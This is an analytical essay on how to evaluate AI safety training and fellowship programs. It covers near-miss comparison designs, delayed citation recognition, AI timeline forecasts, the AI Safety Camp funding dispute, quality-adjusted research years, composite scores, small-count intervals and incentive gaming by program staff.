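*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) studied a program that brought young doctors to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for two or three years of research training. The program counted as military service, so during the Vietnam War many doctors applied who might otherwise have had no interest in research. The sample was 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not.

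| | Attended | Did not attend | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career publications | 77.8 | 37.3 | +109% | +64% |
| First job in research | 69% | 46% | 23 points | 17 points |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | 3.7 times the odds | 1.8 times the odds |

The elite here are people who won a Nobel Prize, joined the National Academies or received one of two other major honors. To make the adjustment, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each applicant's chance of attending from his early publications, medical school and other records. They gave more weight to unusual cases, such as a man with a strong record who did not get in, and made a similar correction for people who left research. The adjustment removed a large part of the apparent effect, but the rest was still impressive for such a short program.

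The adjustment cannot correct for anything the interviewers noticed but did not record. The men who attended had also applied to more NIH institutes (3.9 on average, compared with 2.9), so they may have wanted research careers more. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the interviewers could recognize future scientists. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought his background in literature had helped him more than his interest in hormones, because his interviewer's wife, a poet, complained that her husband's colleagues never talked about books. The interviewers had less information about the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, yet the estimated effect was at least as large among them, which is a better argument than Varmus's story.

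The choice of comparison group determined which questions researchers could answer. In 2011, Khot and colleagues compared the program's alumni with a random sample of medical school faculty and found that the alumni were twice as likely to become department chairs. But because everyone in the comparison group already had an academic job, they could not tell whether the program turned doctors into researchers, which may have been its most important effect.

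An evaluator would have seen the difference in first jobs soon after training ended. The largest successes took much longer. Varmus was at NIH in the late 1960s and won his Nobel Prize in 1989. When the study's records ended in 2017, the youngest of the men was 65, but two-thirds were still working, so the records don't cover their full careers.

### The Markey Scholars

The Markey Scholars program gave young biomedical researchers in the United States up to seven years of funding, starting before their first faculty job. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Markey Scholars Program* (2006) compared 113 scholars with 63 top-ranked candidates and 64 other competitive candidates who had not received the award.

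| | Scholars | Top-ranked candidates | Competitive candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean articles in 14 years | 44.1 | 36.5 | 34.8 |
| Median articles in 14 years | 36 | 30 | 34 |
| Mean citations | 3,808 | 2,007 | 1,503 |
| Median citations | 2,475 | 1,426 | 980 |
| NIH grants in ten years | 3.3 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Years to first major NIH grant | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The scholars won 74% more NIH grants than the competitive candidates but only 3% more than the top-ranked candidates, a difference that chance could easily explain. A committee that compared them only with the competitive candidates might have credited the award with gains that came from selecting strong people.

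The size of the scholars' lead also depended on the measure. Their mean number of articles was 27% higher than that of competitive candidates, but their median was only 6% higher, because a few scholars were extremely productive. Their lead in citations was large by both mean and median. Scholars also won their first major grant an average of 1.6 years sooner than both groups of candidates. This average covers only people who eventually won such a grant, so if more of the rejected candidates were still waiting, the real gap was wider. A survival curve would have included people who had not yet won a grant.

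The committee compared article counts over the same 14 years of each person's career, regardless of when they had applied. But it counted citations up to 2004 for everyone, so people from the first round had four more years to collect them than people from the fifth. Some groups were also very small, with article counts for 77 scholars but only 32 top-ranked candidates, two of them from the first round. The text and a table give different figures for the share of rejected candidates who worked at top universities (34% and 26% in the text, 24% and 10% in the table), but the share of scholars, 60%, is much higher in either case.

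### Using near misses in AI safety

Near-miss applicants often get help from other sources, so they don't show what happens to people who get none. Two-thirds of the top-ranked Markey candidates had support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute or private foundations, and many of the doctors NIH turned away trained elsewhere. Comparing participants with near-miss applicants therefore measures what a program adds to the next-best option, which is usually what a funder wants to know. Rejection can also harm applicants. One Markey candidate said that missing the award "did take its toll", and any such harm makes the program look more helpful than it was.

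MATS could start such a comparison now, since it made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 other applicants on a waiting list. If 10% of the fellows and 5% of the people on the list later became influential, that would be 12 people compared with about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five rounds of the same size would probably be enough to detect it. Some people on the list will get into a later round, and the evaluator should keep them in the comparison group, because excluding them would remove some of its best members.

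Evaluators of other fellowships have used similar designs. *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* started with 205 alumni of a US cancer-prevention fellowship and compared alumni with applicants who had been interviewed but not selected. *The Impact of Postgraduate Health Technology Innovation Training* compared alumni of Stanford's Biodesign fellowship, which trains people to invent medical technology, with unsuccessful finalists. It called this "clearly an imperfect comparison in important respects" and looked only for large differences.

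An online course that accepts most applicants will have few who were narrowly rejected to compare with participants. An evaluator can instead match participants with similar people who never applied, as in *Broadening participation*, a study of undergraduate science programs. The study matched 743 students on 11 characteristics, including grades and whether they intended to become research scientists, and followed them for more than 20 years. Recording those intentions at the start was important because people may remember them differently once they know how their careers turned out.

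### Papers that take decades to be noticed

Some work takes so long to be recognized that no evaluation could wait for it. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, scored 22 million papers by how late other researchers recognized them. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the first year to its citations in its best year. They measured how far the paper fell below the line each year, divided that gap by the year's citations if there were any, and added up the results. A paper with 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20 citations in successive years scores 40, while one that rises steadily from 0 to 20 scores 0.

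"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" scored papers for delayed recognition and found a continuous range, with no natural boundary between ordinary papers and late discoveries. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, for example, became popular around 2002. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields. An evaluator who searches only for citations in AI safety papers could therefore miss the work that took longest to be recognized.

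Ke and colleagues see this as evidence against judging research by short-term citations. But they also estimate that nearly 90% of papers had already fallen well below their citation peak, so most papers don't require a long wait. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming widely cited later. If all of the 220 or so papers on MATS's website went unnoticed for five years, that rate would produce about 0.2 late successes. The chance of late recognition is a good reason not to dismiss an individual paper, but it is too small to justify putting off judgment of a whole program.

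### Evaluation dates and AI timelines

A ten-year follow-up of the summer 2026 fellows would end in 2036. If AI systems take over most AI research before then, the results will come too late to help anyone decide which programs to fund.

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The term roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather use it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

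The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these forecasts rest on the wrong evidence. Citing data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, he argues that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply, and that the gap between the forecasts and real work is growing. If he is right, funders may have many more years to use an evaluation's results.

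The forecasts also change too fast for a long evaluation to follow. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast only slightly earlier dates. The jump to 2027 came three months later. An evaluator who tied a study's date to the latest forecast would have had to reschedule it repeatedly within a year.

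A funder who accepts the November forecast should evaluate programs now, using the cohorts of 2022 to 2024, which already have two to four years of results. The most useful measures would be whether alumni hold posts where they can affect AI development in 2027 and whether evaluators can trace any decisions to them. Citations that arrive in 2031 would hardly matter. If the decisive period instead begins around 2045, the funder can wait until 2036 and have nine years to act on the findings. Judging programs after one year would then wrongly favor those that produce quick results.

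Suppose half of Program C's alumni influence someone within a year and the rest never do. In Program D, 20% of alumni influence someone within a year and 80% do within five years. If influence counts only before a deadline, C is better with a one-year deadline and D is better with a five-year one. A funder who thinks these two deadlines are equally likely should expect 50% of either program's alumni to influence someone in time. A funder who thinks the one-year deadline is more likely should prefer C, assuming the programs cost the same and their alumni's influence is equally valuable.

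Real deadlines are less sharp. People would still have to decide how to use and regulate AI researchers after they arrived, and someone who had spent five years learning about policy might be especially useful then. Companies or governments might also slow development, which would leave more time than even the shortest forecasts allow.

Given this uncertainty, it makes sense to evaluate each cohort several times. For the people who finished a program in summer 2026, the schedule might be:

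| Date | Time since the program | Measures worth using |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Six months | Jobs, mentors' ratings, any decisions traced to alumni |
| Mid-2028 | Two years | Share who have published, first uses of their work by other groups |
| 2031 | Five years | Citations, new agendas and organizations, peer nominations |
| 2036 | Ten years | Careers compared with those of near-miss applicants |

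The early rounds would add little work, since staff need to collect most of the same records for the later ones. The funder should decide in advance which results at each date would lead it to expand or close the program. Otherwise supporters can treat a good result in 2028 as final and a bad one as premature.

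## Comparing programs when the measures disagree

A funder who keeps to that schedule will have several measures for every program, and different programs will often score best on different measures. AI Safety Camp's organizers faced this problem in January 2024, when they were running the ninth edition as volunteers and told donors there would be no tenth without more money. Much of the argument that followed was about how to judge the camp.

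### The dispute over AI Safety Camp

The organizers had commissioned an impact assessment from Arb Research, which also compiles the *Shallow review*. Arb surveyed alumni, tracked 101 participants, and concluded that 5–10% of them, or about five to ten people, had plausibly become AI safety researchers. *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024) gives a preliminary cost of about $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. If the lower cost corresponds to the higher rate, the camp spent about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant, so most of the range in cost per researcher comes from uncertainty about whether roughly five people became researchers.

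Arb also had ties to the camp. Arb's two directors are alumni, and AI Safety Camp lists Arb among the organizations that grew out of camp conversations. On LessWrong, Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organizers, explained that one of the directors had stood back and given the job to an evaluator with no connection to the camp. A commenter still thought the payment mattered a lot, because people rarely say very negative things in public about whoever is paying them. Linda Linsefors, the other organizer, answered that the organizers had asked for an honest evaluation, largely to test their own beliefs. Ellen himself advised readers to treat the result with some skepticism.

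Nobody in the discussion offered a different count. Thomas Kwa, the most detailed critic, objected to counting researchers at all. He argued that a few people produce most of the value, so it would be better to measure the value of all the research alumni produce. He found only two papers from 2022 or later on the camp's list, one in a second-tier journal and one at a workshop, and thought this was poor for a program with 52 participants in its latest edition. He also expected the best applicants to choose MATS.

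Lucius Bushnaq, an alum who worked at Apollo and had just given the camp €5,000, looked at the same list and came to the opposite conclusion. The list had only eight papers, going back to the first camp in 2018, so he saw little sign of a decline. If the early camps were as good as Kwa's colleagues said, the number of papers had never been a good measure of quality. Bushnaq thought that four of the six people on his own team, Apollo's interpretability team, were alumni. This is backward tracing from one small team.

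Linsefors pointed out that the list covered only papers from camp projects. She said most of the value came from training people who published later, such as Marius Hobbhahn. She agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average than those at MATS, but said this was deliberate. The camp takes people selective programs miss, and some of them get into MATS afterwards.

Oliver Habryka evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for earlier editions. He still felt good about those grants, but he recommended against funding a later edition. He had looked mainly at the proposed projects and the people leading them, and he found the leaders much weaker than in past years. Even if Arb's count was exactly right, it covered earlier camps, which he considered better than the later one.

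| | What they looked at | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Arb Research | New researchers per dollar | $12,000–$30,000 each |
| Kwa | Recent papers and competition for talent | Probably worse than it used to be |
| Bushnaq | His own career and those of colleagues | Excellent |
| Habryka | Projects and leaders in a planned edition | Much weaker than before |

Most of the disagreement was about measures, but some was about facts. One critic assumed that a camp team had spent 24 person-weeks on a post, while a team member put the figure at 12 to 15. Habryka claimed that project leaders had become weaker, which an evaluator could test by asking raters to compare old and new proposals without seeing their dates. Linsefors suspected that the proposals didn't suit Habryka's taste, and noted that his fund had stopped supporting the camp just as money for AI safety became much scarcer. Nobody knew how many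 successful alumni would have succeeded without the camp. Linsefors had asked Arb to interview the most successful ones about this for a second report.

The camp's own totals don't resolve the disagreement. In its appeal for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp counted 43 alumni jobs and ten new organizations. The detailed list has 29 jobs and at least 16 founders, so the 43 probably includes founders. The camp reported 251 participants in its first eight editions, and another 130 joined the ninth. If nobody is counted twice, 43 is about 11% of all these participants. That is close to the top of Arb's range, but it includes people who would have entered the field anyway and leaves out independent researchers. The ten organizations include Apollo, which MATS also claims.

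Some donors took other donors' reluctance as evidence. Austin Chen, who gave a small amount to AI Safety Camp, wrote that he didn't know how good the camps had been and was confused that others weren't more eager to fund them. *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising*, by a former participant, calls the track record excellent and blames the funding shortage on other factors, including the camp's combination of technical research with campaigns to pause AI. The writer also thinks the standard for project leaders is probably too low, but relied on other people's opinions and had not studied the projects. If donors are holding back because other donors are, their refusals are weak evidence about the camp's quality.

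AI Safety Camp did survive, and had run 11 editions by early 2026. It now plans to examine applicants' research assumptions more rigorously, which should partly address Habryka's objection.

### Quality-adjusted research years

Kwa's complaint about simply counting researchers is serious. Suppose a camp produces one researcher for every $20,000 and a selective fellowship produces one for every $200,000, but the fellowship's researchers are worth 20 times as much on average. The camp then produces ten times as many researchers per dollar but only half as much value. To make this comparison, a funder has to weight each researcher by their estimated value.

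The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* does so with quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. The center, known as CAIS, is a nonprofit that has run several programs of its own. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning who is at peak productivity. The scientist works on something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making models resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the model calculates:

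QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × the sum over a career of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

Scientist-equivalence is the value of an hour of someone's work relative to an hour of a research scientist's work. CAIS set it at 10 for professors and 0.1 for engineers and PhD students. The benefit of a program is the number of QARYs with it minus the number without it.

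In CAIS's simplest example, a $200,000 program supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and then working for 58 years. The program shifts their research from a topic with a relevance of 0 to adversarial robustness, which has a relevance of 1. Each participant therefore adds 0.02 × 58, or 1.16 QARYs. Together the ten add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

CAIS then applied the full model to four student programs. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day program for high school students and included a scholarship. MLSS was a discontinued CAIS summer course in machine-learning safety. The student group was an invented composite of well-funded groups at top universities, and the stipend program paid undergraduates to do safety research.

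| | Atlas | MLSS | Student group | Stipends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $9,000,000 | $330,000 | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| Average ability of students | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| QARYs per $1 million, before ability and relevance | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| After ability and relevance | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| After productivity, departures and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

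Ability makes little difference here. The undergraduates and high school students all score between 0.9 and 1.1, and PhD students in the student group score 1.5. Relevance matters far more, since CAIS gave research on trojans (hidden behaviors planted in a model) a 10 and used 100 in some examples. A program that moves a few people from a topic scored 0 to one scored 100 therefore does very well.

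Atlas scored lower than the student group almost entirely because of its cost. In the model, Atlas produced 43 QARYs and the student group 50, but Atlas cost 26 times as much. If Atlas had produced the same 43 for $350,000, roughly what the student group cost, it would have scored about 123 per $1 million, not far behind the student group's 140. MLSS also cost about as much as the student group, but its estimate was only 6.4 QARYs, mainly because CAIS thought the course did little to change what its students later worked on. The student group also had more participants for the money, and some were PhD students who would start research sooner.

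CAIS's low ranking of its own course is reassuring, but the inputs are mostly guesses by its staff and by people running programs. Atlas's organizers were too busy to discuss the inputs for their program, so CAIS tried to err on the generous side. The model also ignores Atlas's aims beyond technical research. One reader searched CAIS's published code for the ability score of 10 that CAIS had given a hypothetical scientist used for comparison, and reported finding only scores of 1.

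The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) applies the same approach to events for working researchers. A social event at the NeurIPS conference cost $5,200 and scored 29,000 QARYs per $1 million, about 6,000 times Atlas's score. That score depends on a guess that attendees would shift their research very slightly toward safety for years afterwards. CAIS admits that its method for estimating relevance is not robust, and recommends comparing participants' research before and after a program with that of a control group. Until someone does this, funders should give the 6,000-fold difference little weight.

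### Changing one assumption

The time discount is the easiest assumption to test. CAIS treats research done a year from now as worth 20% less than research done today, because early work can do more to shape a young field. At that rate, about six years of research done eight years from now are worth one year of research done today. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, perhaps because future models will be better to study, the figure is only 0.23 years.

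Two hypothetical programs show how this affects a ranking. The first, for PhD students, produces ten research years, all two years from now, while the second, for school students, produces 30, all eight years from now.

| Time discount | PhD program | School program |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 30% | 4.9 | 1.7 |

The school program ranks higher at 10% and lower at the other two rates, although neither program has changed. CAIS found a similar reversal in its own model, where the student group ranks first among the four student programs when the discount is very high and ties for last when it is very low. The order of the other three is more stable because they all train people who would start research at similar times.

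Relevance has an even larger effect on the totals. CAIS calculates that a program's estimated benefit could differ by a factor of 1,000 between two plausible views about which research matters. CAIS's numbers are of little use to a funder who disagrees with its choice of topics, though the funder could enter their own in the code.

Some choices are part of a measure's definition, so testing its inputs won't reveal them. The Center for AI Safety states that QARYs assign no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. GovAI or Horizon could therefore change a national law and earn almost no QARYs.

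### Three programs at two dates

Keeping the five measures separate avoids that problem, but then someone has to compare them. Suppose Program A is a theory workshop with 40 alumni, Program B is a research fellowship with 200, and Program C is a policy fellowship with 60. An evaluator follows all the alumni and records the results three and ten years after the programs. The figures in brackets are per 100 alumni.

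| Three years after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per alum | 5 | 40 | 3 |
| Agendas founded | 0 | 1 (0.5) | 0 |
| Lab leads | 0 | 2 (1.0) | 0 |
| Policy changes | 0 | 0 | 2 (3.3) |
| Peer nominations | 4 (10.0) | 30 (15.0) | 8 (13.3) |

| Ten years after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations per alum | 60 | 90 | 10 |
| Agendas founded | 4 (10.0) | 5 (2.5) | 0 |
| Lab leads | 3 (7.5) | 12 (6.0) | 1 (1.7) |
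| Policy changes | 0 | 1 (0.5) | 7 (11.7) |
| Peer nominations | 25 (62.5) | 40 (20.0) | 20 (33.3) |

At three years, B is ahead on every measure except policy changes. At ten years, B is ahead only on citations, while A is ahead on agendas, lab leads and nominations, and C is still ahead on policy changes. A funder who chose one program after three years would probably have kept B and closed A.

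The early evidence against A was weak because many of its alumni's records were still censored. B's lead on agendas came from one person. Even if A's alumni had been as likely as B's to found an agenda within three years, there would have been an 82% chance that none of the 40 did.

The ten-year result depends on dividing by the number of alumni. B's alumni have 18,000 citations in total, compared with A's 2,400, and they also have more agendas, lab posts and nominations. B's staff could therefore report that their program leads on four of the five measures at both dates. A's staff could report that theirs leads on three of the five after ten years.

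Neither report would include cost. A's alumni found four times as many agendas per person as B's, so A can cost up to four times as much per alum before B becomes the cheaper source of agendas. For lab leads, A can cost only up to 25% more per alum before B becomes the cheaper source.

### How much a small count can show

Program A has a higher rate of lab leads than Program B, 7.5% compared with 6%, but the difference depends on one person. If one of A's three lab leads had taken a different job, or if a coder had classified one of them as a senior researcher, A's rate would fall to 5%, below B's.

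The credit rule can also reverse the order. Suppose two of A's three lab leads also attended B, and both programs counted them in full. Splitting the credit equally leaves A with two lab leads (5%) and B with 11 (5.5%), which puts B ahead even though no one's career has changed.

A 95% interval is the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For agendas, A's four out of 40 gives an interval of about 3–24%, and B's five out of 200 gives about 1–6%. The ranges overlap, so the true rate could be 5% in both programs, but the overlap doesn't prove that the programs are equal. A direct test is more informative. If founders were equally common among the alumni of both programs, A would have at least four of the nine agendas by chance about 4% of the time. If A had one fewer founder, that figure would rise to 13%. Five measures and three programs allow 15 such comparisons,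 so one result at the 4% level would be unsurprising even if all three programs were identical.

These calculations assume that each agenda has a different founder and that the founders acted independently. Four people who met at A's workshop may have started their agendas after the same conversation. In that case A had one lucky event instead of four, and the interval is too narrow.

A count of zero needs an interval too. When none of n people has had a result, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n. None of A's 40 alumni changed a policy, so their true rate could be as high as about 7.5%.

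C's lead over B on policy is much better supported. C's seven policy changes from 60 alumni give an interval of about 5–23%, while B's one from 200 gives an upper limit of about 3%. Even if further tracing discredited four of C's seven, C would have three from 60 alumni, or 5%, ten times B's rate.

### What a single score hides

A funder may want one number for each program. A common way to get one is to give the best program on each measure 100 points, score the others in proportion, and take a weighted average. On lab leads after ten years, for example, A gets 100 and B gets 6 / 7.5 × 100, or 80. The result depends on the weights:

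| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each measure | 73 | 48 | 37 |
| 60% for citations, 10% for each of the others | 70 | 74 | 24 |
| 60% for policy changes, 10% for each of the others | 37 | 26 | 69 |

Each program comes first in one row. Someone who sees only "A: 73, B: 48, C: 37" can't tell that A has never changed a policy, or that a funder interested mainly in policy should prefer C. Even equal weights, which look neutral, imply a rate of exchange between measures. In the first row, C would gain 3.3 points if one of its alumni founded an agenda, the same as if its alumni received 900 more citations in total. Nobody chose that rate, which follows from the scaling and from how well the best program on each measure happened to do.

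Because of the scaling, adding another program can also reverse the order of two programs. Suppose the evaluator uses the second row's weights, which put B ahead of A by 74 to 70, and then adds a Program D whose alumni have 300 citations each and no other results. A's and B's citations now earn fewer points because they are scaled against D's. A falls to 42 and B to 32, which puts A ahead even though neither program's results have changed.

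The measures also overlap. Someone who founds a research agenda will often receive citations and peer nominations for the same work, so an equally weighted score may count one achievement three times. Averaging ranks instead of scores has similar problems, as Open Philanthropy's widely varying ranks in its 2020 survey showed.

The case for scores is the same as for 80,000 Hours' impact adjustments: a funder has to make these judgments anyway and may as well write them down. The Center for AI Safety adds that explicit models help people find the assumption they disagree about, but this works only if readers can replace the weights with their own.

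### When funding depends on one measure

Program staff will respond to whatever measure determines their funding. Suppose a funder pays $10,000 for every participant who has an AI safety job a year later. One applicant has a 90% chance of such a job with the program and 85% without it. Another has a 40% chance with it and 10% without it. The program would receive an average of $9,000 for admitting the first applicant and $4,000 for admitting the second, even though it would raise the first applicant's chance of a job by only 5 percentage points and the second's by 30.

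Programs may be tempted to game other measures too. When a program is judged by citations, staff can admit people with strong publication records and steer them toward popular topics. When it is judged by how many fellows found organizations, staff can encourage a fellow to start a new one when joining an existing one would be more useful. When it is judged by peer nominations, staff can gain more of them by inviting likely nominators to give talks.

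Staff can also choose when to measure. US job-training agencies once received awards that depended partly on how many trainees had jobs when they officially finished. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found in 2004 that agencies timed those finishing dates to increase their awards, and that this seemed to make the training less effective. A fellowship that can decide when someone becomes an alum could likewise time that decision to improve its results.

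Ellen made a related point in AI Safety Camp's LessWrong discussion. He wrote that prestige can indicate merit, but that a program can also pursue it directly to attract mentors and grantmakers. He said the camp pursued neither prestige nor papers in selective venues, so it was better to treat papers as a check afterwards. This argument favors a program with few papers, but it is sound, because a measure is usually more informative about a program that was not trying to raise it.

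A funder's tastes can have the same effect as a formal target. In AI Safety Camp's discussion of its earlier funding case, Ellen said he had heard that another organization had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked. This claim is secondhand, and Open Philanthropy had not funded the camp, so it is weak evidence about that funder. Still, a program with one main donor has an obvious reason to choose topics that donor likes.

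Funders can reduce these pressures by paying for a fixed period and using several measures to decide on renewal. They can also have someone outside the program set the measurement dates and check a random sample of the claims. These steps don't remove the incentive to admit people who would succeed anyway. To remove it, funders need to compare participants with near-miss applicants or some other comparison group.

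### What to publish

A report on A, B and C should let readers with different priorities reach their own rankings. That requires more than the two tables above:

- All the measures that the evaluator chose in advance, including those on which a program did badly. For citations, this means the median as well as the mean.
- The date of each measurement and how long each cohort had been out of the program.
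- The number of people who started the program, the number whom the evaluator could trace, and the total cost.
- The credit rule, with the results under at least one alternative.
- An interval for every rare outcome, including the zeros.
- The smallest change that would reverse each ranking.

For lab leads, the entry might read: "After ten years, 3 of A's 40 alumni (7.5%, interval 2–20%) and 12 of B's 200 (6%, interval 3–10%) led safety work at a lab. Both programs receive full credit for shared alumni. B would have the higher rate if one of A's three did not qualify, or if the programs split credit for the two people who attended both." The entry shows that the evidence doesn't favor either program.

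An evaluator who also publishes a composite score should publish its weights and the weights at which the order changes. If the other four measures share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once citations get more than about 54% of the total. A funder who would never give citations that much weight can ignore the reversal.

AI Safety Camp's donors could have used a table with one row per edition, showing how many people participated, how many of them the evaluator had traced, how many were now doing safety research, and how outside raters had scored the projects. Habryka was concerned about editions after 2021, so he could have compared those rows with the earlier ones. Another column could have listed later publications by recent alumni, which Kwa wanted to see but had no time to count.
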